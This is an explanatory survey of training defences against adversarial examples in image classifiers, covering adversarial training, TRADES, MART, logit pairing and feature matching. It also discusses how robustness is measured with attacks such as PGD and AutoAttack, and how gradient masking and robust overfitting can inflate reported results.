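# Training defences that align clean and adversarial features or suppress channels by importance

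## Adversarial examples, internal features and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Image classifiers are the most studied case. Pixel changes too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify a photograph it had labelled correctly, often with high confidence. The effect of these changes grows through the network's layers until the internal activations resemble those of a different object. Since 2018 researchers have proposed two families of training defence that act on these activations. Some add a loss term that pulls the internal representation of an attacked input towards that of the clean original. Others add a module that learns how much each part of the representation matters to the prediction and scales it up or down. Most of these defences build on an older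 method, adversarial training, and their reported gains may be overstated if the attacks used to test them were weak.

The literature limits attackers to a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change they may make to any pixel value, because an attacker without limits could replace the whole image. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, so each value on the 0-to-255 scale can change by at most 8. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a particular attack within the budget. No attack tries every permitted change, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value that a stronger attack may lower.

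### Adversarial training, TRADES and MART

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change. L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The inner maximisation finds the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation finds weights that keep the loss low even in that worst case. Adversarial training (AT) alternates between the two, generating fresh adversarial examples at each step and then updating the weights on them.

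Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximate attack. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

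$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

They attributed its success to networks behaving almost linearly around an input, so that thousands of tiny pixel changes, all pushing the output the same way, add up. One of their test networks misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of the same kind. After each step it clips the image back into the permitted range, and it usually starts from a random point inside that range. PGD-20 takes 20 steps. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would also resist any other attack that uses only gradients. They also found that training on FGSM examples at the larger budgets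 gave no robustness to PGD, because the network overfitted to the narrow set of images that one step can produce. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained against seven-step PGD, reached 87.3% clean accuracy, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD-20. The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so training against PGD lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points.

TRADES makes that price adjustable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into its ordinary error and a "boundary error", the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for the attacker to push them across. Their objective has one term for each:

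$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network outputs for x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two such lists are identical and grows as they differ more. The first term is small when the network classifies clean images correctly. The second is small when the network gives similar outputs for the clean and the attacked image, even if both are wrong, because it doesn't use the label. On a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, increasing the weight β from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

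MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) starts from an observation about which training images matter. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, took the 13% of training images that an adversarially trained network got wrong even without an attack, and retrained the network with those images left unperturbed. Robustness fell sharply. Leaving an equal number of correctly classified images unperturbed made little difference. Their objective therefore leans on the misclassified ones:

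$$L_{\text{MART}} = \mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'),y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

The factor 1 − p_y(x) gives the matching term more weight when the network assigns the correct class a low probability on the clean image. BCE is a "boosted" cross-entropy, −log p_y(x′) − log(1 − max_{k≠y} p_k(x′)), which also penalises a high probability for the strongest wrong class. MART generates the adversarial example x′ by running PGD on plain cross-entropy, whereas TRADES generates its own by maximising the KL term. On CIFAR-10 under PGD-20, Wang and colleagues measured robust accuracies of 47.6% for standard adversarial training, 50.3% for TRADES and 55.6% for MART.

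TRADES and MART compare the clean and attacked images at the network's output. Defences that align features compare them at internal layers instead.

### Channels, pooling and a four-channel example

A convolutional network slides small learned filters across its input. Each filter produces a map, called a channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Each later layer uses its own filters to combine the previous layer's channels into new ones. Early filters respond to edges and colours, and late ones to parts of objects. After most layers, a rectifier (ReLU) sets negative values to zero.

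Towards the end of the network, global average pooling reduces each channel to a single number, its mean over all positions. For channel k with height H and width W,

$$a_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} f_k(i,j)$$

A ResNet-18 has 512 channels at this point, so it represents an image as 512 non-negative activations, one per channel. The final linear layer has one weight per channel for each class. It multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results to get that class's score, or logit. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin is the true class's logit minus the logit of its closest rival. Ignoring constant offsets, it equals each activation times the difference between the two classes' weights for that channel, summed over all channels. The margin is positive when the network predicts the true class.

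Four invented channels are enough to show what an attack does at this stage.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, true class minus rival | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | |
| Clean activation | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Contribution, clean | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Adversarial activation | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | |
| Contribution, adversarial | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

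The attack has lowered the activation of the channel that most supports the true class and raised the activations of two that count against it. The margin falls from 3.0 to −0.5, so the prediction flips. The squared distance between the two lists of activations is 1 + 0 + 1 + 2.25 = 4.25.

In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) sorted the channels of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 by their final-layer weights and found that clean images mostly activate the channels that support the correct class, while adversarial images amplify those that count against it. Adversarial training narrowed the gap, but roughly 150 of the 512 channels, all with weights against the true class, still responded much more strongly to attacked images than to clean ones. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) had reported a similar pattern,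 in which attacked images activate the channels more evenly, including many that clean images of the same class rarely use.

One remedy is to reduce the distance between clean and attacked activations. If training halved every displacement in the example, the attacked activations would be (2.5, 1, 1, 0.75), the squared distance would drop to about 1.06 and the margin would be 1.25, giving a correct prediction. The margin can change by at most the length of the weight vector times the length of the displacement. The squared length of the weights here is 3.25, so with a clean margin of 3.0, a displacement with squared length below 9/3.25, or about 2.77, cannot change the prediction. This guarantee holds only if the weights and the clean margin stay fixed, and training changes both. Dividing every activation by ten would cut the original squared distance to 0.0425, but the attacked image would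 still be misclassified. A loss on distance therefore needs to be combined with a classification loss.

The other remedy is to scale down the harmful channels. Multiplying channels 3 and 4 by zero raises the attacked margin from −0.5 to 2.5 and the clean margin from 3.0 to 3.5. However, which channels are harmful depends on the true class, and at test time the network has only its own guess. If the guess is the rival class, the module suppresses channels 1 and 2 instead, and the attacked margin falls to −3.0. Such a module can therefore make an error worse, and an attacker who knows about it has a reason to target the guess.

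### The attacks used in evaluation

Most evaluations are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker either works from the network's outputs alone or crafts examples on a substitute network, hoping they also fool the original.

FGSM and PGD both increase the cross-entropy loss. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack (CW, or C&W) instead maximises the largest wrong logit minus the correct logit, which is the negative of the margin. In the four-channel example this quantity rises from −3.0 to 0.5, and the attack succeeds once it is above zero. Mądry and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues, maximised it with PGD steps. Attacks reported as C&W vary in strength, however. Zhang and colleagues listed a C&W result of 81.2% for a TRADES network that scored 56.6% under PGD-20, so their version was evidently far weaker than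 those in other papers.

Uneven testing of this sort led to AutoAttack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identified two weaknesses in ordinary PGD. The first is its fixed step size, which leaves the attack stuck on a plateau if chosen poorly. The second is the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Multiplying all logits by a large constant causes this without changing any decisions. The test can then greatly overstate a network's robustness. A CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019) had 81.3% accuracy on clean images and 79.7% under a strong gradient attack on cross-entropy, but an attack on a loss that ignores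 the scale of the logits reduced its accuracy to 41.2%.

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls (Auto-PGD, or APGD). One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses the "difference of logits ratio", which divides the margin by a gap between other logits so that rescaling the logits has no effect. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. Square Attack is a black-box random search that needs only the output scores and makes up to 5,000 queries per image. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published deterministic models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of them, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. Robust accuracy fell by only 3.0 points for Mądry and colleagues'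 network and 3.4 for the TRADES network.

Defences that worked on internal features fared worse. Prototype conformity loss, which pulls the features of each class together and pushes the class centres apart, fell from a reported 32.3% to 0.3%. The k-winners-take-all method, which keeps only the k largest activations in a layer, fell from 52.4% to 18.5%. AutoAttack has since become the common way to measure robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defences with AutoAttack, covered more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

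*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of attack matters, even for a sound network. It reports results for one adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under the usual series of attacks.

| Attack | What it does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | clean test images | 85.04% |
| FGSM | one gradient step | 56.96% |
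| PGD-20 | 20 gradient steps on cross-entropy | 49.12% |
| C&W | attack on the logit margin | 48.19% |
| PGD-100 | 100 gradient steps on cross-entropy | 47.51% |
| AutoAttack | worst case over four attacks | 44.28% |

Accuracy differs by nearly 13 points between FGSM and AutoAttack. A three-point gain reported for a defence under PGD-20 is smaller than the gap between PGD-20 and AutoAttack on the undefended baseline.

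Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, because a fixed set of attacks cannot exploit the particular design of a new defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker finds the component that the defence depends on and writes a loss that targets it. For example, if a module uses a small extra classifier to decide which channels to suppress, the attacker can add that classifier's loss to the objective and fool it and the main network at once. Standard AutoAttack uses only the final logits. Adaptive attacks take skill and differ from one defence to the next, which is probably why many papers report only AutoAttack or weaker tests.

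### Signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The network by Atzmon and colleagues is a mild case, since a better loss function was enough to expose the masking. Operations that cannot be differentiated, such as selecting the k largest activations, can also mask gradients, as can a loss surface so jagged that following its slope does not help the attacker.

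The usual warning signs of gradient masking are attack results in the wrong order. An iterative attack should beat a one-step attack, and an attacker with full access to the model should beat one without. Wang and colleagues made these comparisons for MART, added a gradient-free attack that did no better than PGD, and concluded that their gains did not come from masking. Such checks can catch a bad defence, but passing them is weak evidence of robustness. Croce and Hein tested a model by Kim and Wang (2020) with a reported robust accuracy of 57.2%. Its accuracy was 61.3% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and 56.6% under the gradient attack on cross-entropy, so the results were in the expected order. The gradient attack with the scale-free loss reduced it to 35.9%.

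Masking can also appear by accident. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class sibling of CIFAR-10, with identical settings and different random seeds. Two of the runs came out like this:

| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
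| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable network scores higher than the other on clean images and under PGD-10, so anyone choosing between them on those figures would pick it, even though it is half as robust. The weakness shows up under the black-box Square Attack. With β at 3 and 256 images per training batch, seven of ten seeds showed a gap of at least 8 points between PGD-10 and Square Attack, compared with none when β was 6.

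Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the matching term. The attack in TRADES changes an image to move the network's output away from its clean output, while training pulls the two outputs together. Training can therefore reach weights at which the attack's gradient steps no longer separate them. In some epochs, the training images were easier to classify after the attack than before it. Feature alignment could have the same problem because its losses also reward agreement between a clean input and its attacked version. A small distance between their features may mean that the features are stable or that the attack has stopped working.

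### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

Longer training seldom hurts test accuracy in ordinary deep learning, but it can reduce robust accuracy in adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked accuracy under PGD-10 throughout. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, even though the loss on the training images kept decreasing. They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, robust accuracy fell by 22.8 percentage points.

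Papers therefore report the best checkpoint (the saved copy of the network with the highest robust accuracy during training), the last one, or both. Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last can make the first method look better than it is. TRADES had reported 56.6% robust accuracy against about 47% for standard adversarial training, and most of the field attributed the gain to the method. Rice and colleagues stopped standard adversarial training at its best checkpoint and got 56.8%. They concluded that early stopping alone could match nearly all the algorithmic gains published since Mądry and colleagues' paper.

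The choice between the best and last checkpoint matters even when a paper treats every method alike. Wang and colleagues reported results at both for a larger network, a WideResNet-34-10, under PGD-20. MART led TRADES by 2.2 points at the best checkpoint (58.6% against 56.4%) and by 4.2 at the last (57.4% against 53.2%). About half of its final lead thus came from losing less to overfitting, which benefits someone who trains to the end much more than someone who stops early. Picking the best checkpoint on the test images, as Rice and colleagues did for their headline figures, is also flawed, because the reported number is then the highest of many measurements on the same data. A separate validation set avoids this, provided that the network has not learned to mask the attack used for validation.

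## Adversarial logit pairing: matching outputs, and why the claimed robustness disappeared

By early 2018 adversarial training worked on small images, but nobody had made it work on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and more than a million photographs. Published defences there had error rates of about 99% under strong multi-step attacks. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) reported that one extra loss term raised accuracy under attack to 27.9%. Four months later a second team ran a longer attack on a network that Kannan and colleagues had released and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%.

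### The pairing losses

Kannan and colleagues began with adversarial training, but they trained on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images because this kept clean accuracy higher. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) adds a penalty on the distance between the two sets of logits:

$$L_{\text{ALP}} = J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D\big(f(x_i),\, f(x_i')\big)$$

J is the cross-entropy on the mixed batch, m is the number of image pairs, f(x) is the list of logits for x, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. "Adversarial Logit Pairing" used the L2 loss for the distance D.

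Adversarial training teaches a network that a cat photograph and its attacked version are both cats, but not that the attacked photograph resembles that particular cat more than any other. Matching all the logits for the two images adds this information. Kannan and colleagues expected it to push the network towards features that matter, such as the position of the ears, and away from whatever the attack had exploited. They also suggested matching intermediate features as a next step.

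As a control, they tried pairing clean images with other clean images chosen at random, usually from a different class. This clean logit pairing (CLP) appeared to give a good deal of robustness, even though it should have been useless. They guessed that it worked by keeping the logits small, so they also tested logit squeezing (LSQ), which penalises the size of the logits directly. Both variants add random noise to the training images. Neither needs an attack during training, so both are much faster than training against a k-step attack, which takes roughly k times as long as ordinary training.

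| White-box accuracy | Adversarial training | With ALP | Without adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 93.2% | 96.4% | 86.4% (LSQ) |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 44.4% | 46.9% | 39.1% (CLP) |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 27.9% | not reported |

The ImageNet attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The attacks were targeted, meaning the attacker tries to make the network output a specific wrong class. Kannan and colleagues chose this setting because an untargeted attack on ImageNet can succeed by swapping two similar dog breeds, which means little. Targeted attacks are also easier to defend against. Kannan and colleagues ran eight kinds of attack and reported the worst result, but no attack took more than ten steps.

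### The longer attack

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, started with the evaluation code that came with the defence. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, or until the loss stopped changing. Under the same perturbation budget and the same kind of targeted attack, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly and output the attacker's chosen class for 98.6%. Under an untargeted attack, it classified 0.1% correctly.

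They also plotted the loss around individual test images, moving each image along the sign of its gradient and along a random direction. Around some images, the ALP network's loss was lower and bumpier than an ordinary network's. Gradient steps took longer to climb it, but at the full budget both networks still had accuracy near zero.

Engstrom and colleagues attacked the released network, but Kannan and colleagues told them that the published figures came from other, unreleased networks. The released network had also learned its labels from clean images only, whereas the paper mainly recommended a mix of clean and adversarial images. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, largely closed this gap in the evidence by training a new network with the settings in the ALP paper. It scored 38.1% under ten steps of PGD, higher than the original claim,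 but only 2.1% under 2,000 steps.

Xie and Yuille then changed the settings one at a time to see which mattered. Most made little difference, but raising the number of steps in the training attack from 10 to 30 lifted accuracy under the 2,000-step attack from 3.3% to 23.0%. They also trained networks without the pairing term:

| Training on ImageNet | 10-step training attack | 30-step training attack |
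|---|---|---|
| Clean and adversarial images | 3.2% | 20.9% |
| Clean and adversarial images, with ALP | 3.3% | 23.0% |
| Adversarial images only | 36.8% | 39.2% |

*Accuracy under 2,000 steps of targeted PGD.*

Training on a mix of clean and adversarial images fails almost as badly without pairing, so the pairing term alone doesn't explain the collapse on ImageNet. Xie and Yuille traced much of it to batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales activations using averages over the current batch. Clean and adversarial images have different averages, so a shared estimate doesn't fit either kind well. With separate normalisation for each kind and a 30-step training attack, the mixed network reached 38.3% without pairing and 35.3% with it.

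The original baseline was also weak. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained a ResNet-101 on adversarial images alone, without pairing, and measured 49.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD at the same budget. Their network and training differed from those of Kannan and colleagues in several ways, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, most of ALP's 24-point gain on ImageNet seems to have come from comparing it with adversarial training that had barely worked.

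### Clean pairing and squeezing under a wider search

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested three methods, ALP, CLP and LSQ, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Since nobody had released CLP or LSQ networks, they trained their own. They searched over PGD's step size and number of steps, then ran the attack from 10,000 random starting points on MNIST and 100 on the other datasets. They counted an image as broken if any run succeeded.

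| Network | Default PGD | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CLP | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, LSQ | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CLP | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, LSQ | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, CLP | 12.2% | 0.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, LSQ | 12.8% | 0.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, released ALP network | 31.8% | 3.6% |

For the squeezed MNIST network, taking more and larger steps lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 39.0%, and adding restarts lowered it further to 5.0%. For some images, the search found an adversarial example only from certain starting points. The same attack had much less effect on a network trained on adversarial images alone, lowering its accuracy from 95.2% to 88.0%.

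A test needing less computation would have raised suspicion. Mosbach and colleagues also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at random nearby points. It lowered the squeezed MNIST network's accuracy by 16 points more than default PGD did, even though PGD uses the exact gradient. On the adversarially trained network, the difference was about two points. SPSA still left the squeezed network at 54.1% accuracy, so it could reveal a problem but not how large it was. Random search is more effective. *Square Attack* (2019) reports that a single run of its gradient-free method cut accuracy to 2.6% on the same kind of network and to 6.1% on the CLP network.

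*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) later proposed logit squeezing as a replacement for adversarial training and included two checks for masking on CIFAR-10. Accuracy stopped falling after nine random restarts, and it reached zero when the perturbation size was unlimited. The unlimited attack rules out only the crudest masking, since even a poor attack succeeds if it can replace the whole image. The restart check is more informative, but the accuracy of Mosbach and colleagues' squeezed CIFAR-10 network had already dropped from 27.0% to 7.0% before any restarts, when they changed the attack's step size and number of steps.

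### What ALP adds to adversarial training

ALP did better than its two cheap relatives. Mosbach and colleagues combined it with several kinds of training and ran their strongest attack on each network:

| Images used for the label loss | Pairing | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half clean, half adversarial | no | 88.2% | 7.3% | 9.4% |
| Half clean, half adversarial | yes | 89.9% | 10.5% | 13.5% |
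| Adversarial only | no | 88.0% | 6.7% | 16.3% |
| Adversarial only | yes | 85.7% | 6.4% | 16.5% |
| Clean only | yes | 88.9% | 10.7% | 0.8% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are low because the budget was 16/255. Pairing added between 1.7 and 4.1 points when half the training images were clean, but gave no worthwhile gain when all were adversarial. On Tiny ImageNet, the 0.2-point gain in the adversarial-only case came with a 4.2-point drop in clean accuracy. These tests used 1,000 images each, so a difference of two points is about 20 images and could easily be noise. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether the gains were real robustness or whether the shape of the loss surface just kept their attack from fully maximising the loss.

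The network in the last row learns its labels from clean images alone and uses adversarial images only in the pairing term. It was as robust as an adversarially trained network on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but had almost no robustness on Tiny ImageNet.

ALP may also have uses other than defence. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) measured how often a network's prediction flips as noise, blur or weather effects change an image slightly. Fine-tuning with ALP reduced these flips by 41% on Tiny ImageNet. Ordinary noise isn't chosen to fool the network, so a network can become much steadier under it and still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

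### How a matching penalty can hide adversarial examples

Like the matching term in TRADES, the pairing penalty can shrink because the training attack has stopped working. The penalty depends only on the logits at the clean image and at the point where the attack ends, so training can reshape the loss surface around the image until the attack ends at a harmless point.

An invented one-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose an attacker can move an image along a line by up to 8 units, in steps of 1, and the network's only output is the margin of the correct class. The margin is 3.0 at the clean image, dips to 2.8 at a distance of 1.5, returns to 3.0 at a distance of 3, and then falls steadily to −1.0 at a distance of 8. The attack follows the slope downwards from 0 to 1 and then to 2, where the slope has reversed, so it steps back to 1 and keeps alternating between these two points.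 The margin at both is about 2.87, so the squared difference from the clean image is about 0.02. The training loss includes only this 0.02, even though at a distance of 8 the squared difference is 16 and the prediction is wrong.

A stronger attack gets past the dip easily. A step of 4 jumps over it, and a random start anywhere beyond 3 begins past it. In an image with thousands of pixels, the dips are harder to escape and the share of good starting points can be tiny, which is why Mosbach and colleagues needed so many restarts. More dimensions also offer more ways around a dip, so an attack that runs for longer may find one, as Engstrom and colleagues' attack did.

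Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, had already described this outcome for training against one-step attacks. Such training has two very different best solutions. In one, no permitted change raises the loss much. In the other, which they called degenerate, harmful changes still exist but the one-step attack misses them. Their measurements on an ImageNet network fitted the degenerate case. After adversarial training, the average cosine similarity between the changes found by one-step and multi-step attacks fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradients had also grown larger, so the loss surface around the images still sloped, but in directions that didn't help the one-step attack.

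Multi-step attacks make the degenerate solution harder to reach, but ten steps at a budget of 16/255 were evidently too few on ImageNet. A matching term probably pushes training further towards that solution. Once the network is confident of the right class for an attacked image, cross-entropy on that image can barely fall further, but the matching term still rewards any reduction in the distance between the clean logits and those at the attack's endpoint.

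CLP and LSQ must work differently, because their training doesn't use an attack. A network can satisfy both penalties by shrinking all its logits, which doesn't change its decisions. That alone shouldn't defeat PGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient. Mosbach and colleagues' plots show that these networks also have many local peaks in the loss around their inputs, where a gradient attack can get stuck. It is less clear why the penalties produce those peaks.

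### Why TRADES held up better

TRADES matches outputs too, yet its robustness on CIFAR-10 survived closer testing. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. On MNIST, *Square Attack* left a TRADES network at 92.6% even after 50 restarts. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that TRADES consistently beat standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when both used early stopping. The methods differ in the following ways:

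| | The training attack maximises | The penalty measures | Label loss on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALP as recommended | error on the label (on ImageNet, towards a chosen wrong class) | distance between logits | clean and adversarial images |
| ALP as released for ImageNet | the same | the same | clean images |
| TRADES | divergence between the two outputs | the same divergence | clean images |

Engstrom and colleagues had two objections to ALP's design. It applied the label loss to clean images, unlike standard adversarial training, and its training attack targeted a chosen wrong class instead of searching for the worst error of any kind. The first objection can't explain the difference, because TRADES applies its label loss only to clean images. The second has some support. When Mosbach and colleagues trained with untargeted attacks on Tiny ImageNet, the mixed network without pairing improved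 from 9.4% to 17.9%.

Zhang and colleagues stressed the difference in the attack column, where TRADES uses the same quantity as in its penalty and ALP does not. They also proved, for two-class problems, that a loss of the TRADES form bounds the error under attack, and noted that ALP's squared-error-style penalty has no such guarantee. The bound requires the true maximum over all permitted changes, but training uses whatever PGD finds. If the network learns to make PGD miss this maximum, the guarantee no longer applies.

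An experiment by Li and colleagues is evidence against the choice of attack as the explanation. They kept the TRADES loss but replaced its attack with ordinary PGD on the label, which brings the method close to the released version of ALP. If a matched attack protected TRADES from masking, this change should have made masking worse, but masking disappeared. In the unstable TRADES runs, accuracy under PGD-10 had exceeded accuracy under AutoAttack by 14.7 points on average. With the label-based attack, the gap was 4.2 points, about the same as in healthy runs. Clean accuracy fell from 53.4% in those healthy runs to 50.3%.

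The conditions of training seem to matter more than the choice of attack objective. Li and colleagues' counts of TRADES runs with masking depend on the dataset as well as on the penalty weight β:

| β | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 0 of 6 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 3 |
| 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

Zhang and colleagues' best-known TRADES result used CIFAR-10 and β = 6, the safest combination in the table. ALP became known for its results on ImageNet, which has five times as many classes as Tiny ImageNet, and used a short, targeted attack in training. The clean-label version of ALP also kept its robustness on CIFAR-10, and both methods could lose theirs on Tiny ImageNet. Nobody in this literature seems to have compared ALP and TRADES with all other training conditions equal, so it remains unclear how much of the difference comes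 from their penalties.

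## Matching hidden features during adversarial training, and its conflict with classification

Kannan and colleagues had suggested matching intermediate features as the next step after logits. Hidden layers hold more detail, with 512 pooled activations in a ResNet-18 against ten logits on CIFAR-10. Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, added a feature distance to adversarial training, though they wanted interpretable networks more than robust ones. They had found that a neuron that responds to parrots in real photographs may also respond to attacked images of unrelated objects. Their "consistent loss" is the last term of this objective:

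$$L = \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'),y\big) + \beta\, d\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big)$$

Here φ(x) is the feature of image x and d is a distance. In principle the distance term needs its own attack that moves the feature as far as possible, but Dong and colleagues reused a single FGSM image for both adversarial terms. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 27.6% accuracy under a weak FGSM attack, compared with 4.4% for an ordinary network, but its clean accuracy fell from 66.3% to 54.0%. They didn't train a network on the same FGSM images without the distance term, so the term's contribution is unknown. A one-step test also can't show whether the gain would hold under PGD.

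### The gradient conflict

Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, asked why matching features tends to cost clean accuracy. They began with a plain version of the idea:

$$L_{\text{naive}} = \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'),y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big) + \gamma\, D(z,z')$$

The vectors z and z′ are the pooled activations of a late layer for the clean and the attacked image. D is the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between them, so shrinking all the activations does not reduce it. Training can still reduce it by making the features of all images more alike. On CIFAR-10, the naive loss produced an average cosine similarity of 0.9985 between clean and attacked features, compared with 0.942 for standard adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 82.9%, compared with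 83.8% for standard training, and the classes were less distinct in a plot of the features than they were with the final method.

Two losses conflict when a training step that lowers one raises the other, which happens when the dot product of their gradients is negative. Waseda and colleagues compared the gradient of the classification terms with that of the distance term throughout training. The cosine similarity stayed near zero. The gradients opposed each other for more than 40% of the network's parameters, and larger batches didn't lower that share.

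"Conflict" is a strong word for these figures, because two unrelated gradients would also have a similarity near zero and would oppose each other about half the time. Better evidence comes from splitting the penalty. The network produces both z and z′, so training can close the gap by moving either one:

$$\nabla D(z',z) = \nabla D\big(z',\mathrm{sg}(z)\big) + \nabla D\big(\mathrm{sg}(z'),z\big)$$

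The stop-gradient, sg, treats whatever is inside it as a fixed number. The first part, which Waseda and colleagues call purification, moves the attacked feature towards the clean one. The second part, which they call corruption, moves the clean feature towards the attacked one. Training with only the corruption part conflicted strongly with classification. Training with only the purification part raised the average similarity between the gradients from 0.06 to 0.68.

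The four-channel example from earlier shows the problem with the symmetric penalty. The clean activations were (3, 1, 0.5, 0) and the attacked ones (2, 1, 1.5, 1.5). Training can make them identical in several ways:

| How the gap closes | Activations for both images | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked features move to the clean ones | (3, 1, 0.5, 0) | 3.0 |
| Each moves halfway | (2.5, 1, 1, 0.75) | 1.25 |
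| Clean features move to the attacked ones | (2, 1, 1.5, 1.5) | −0.5 |

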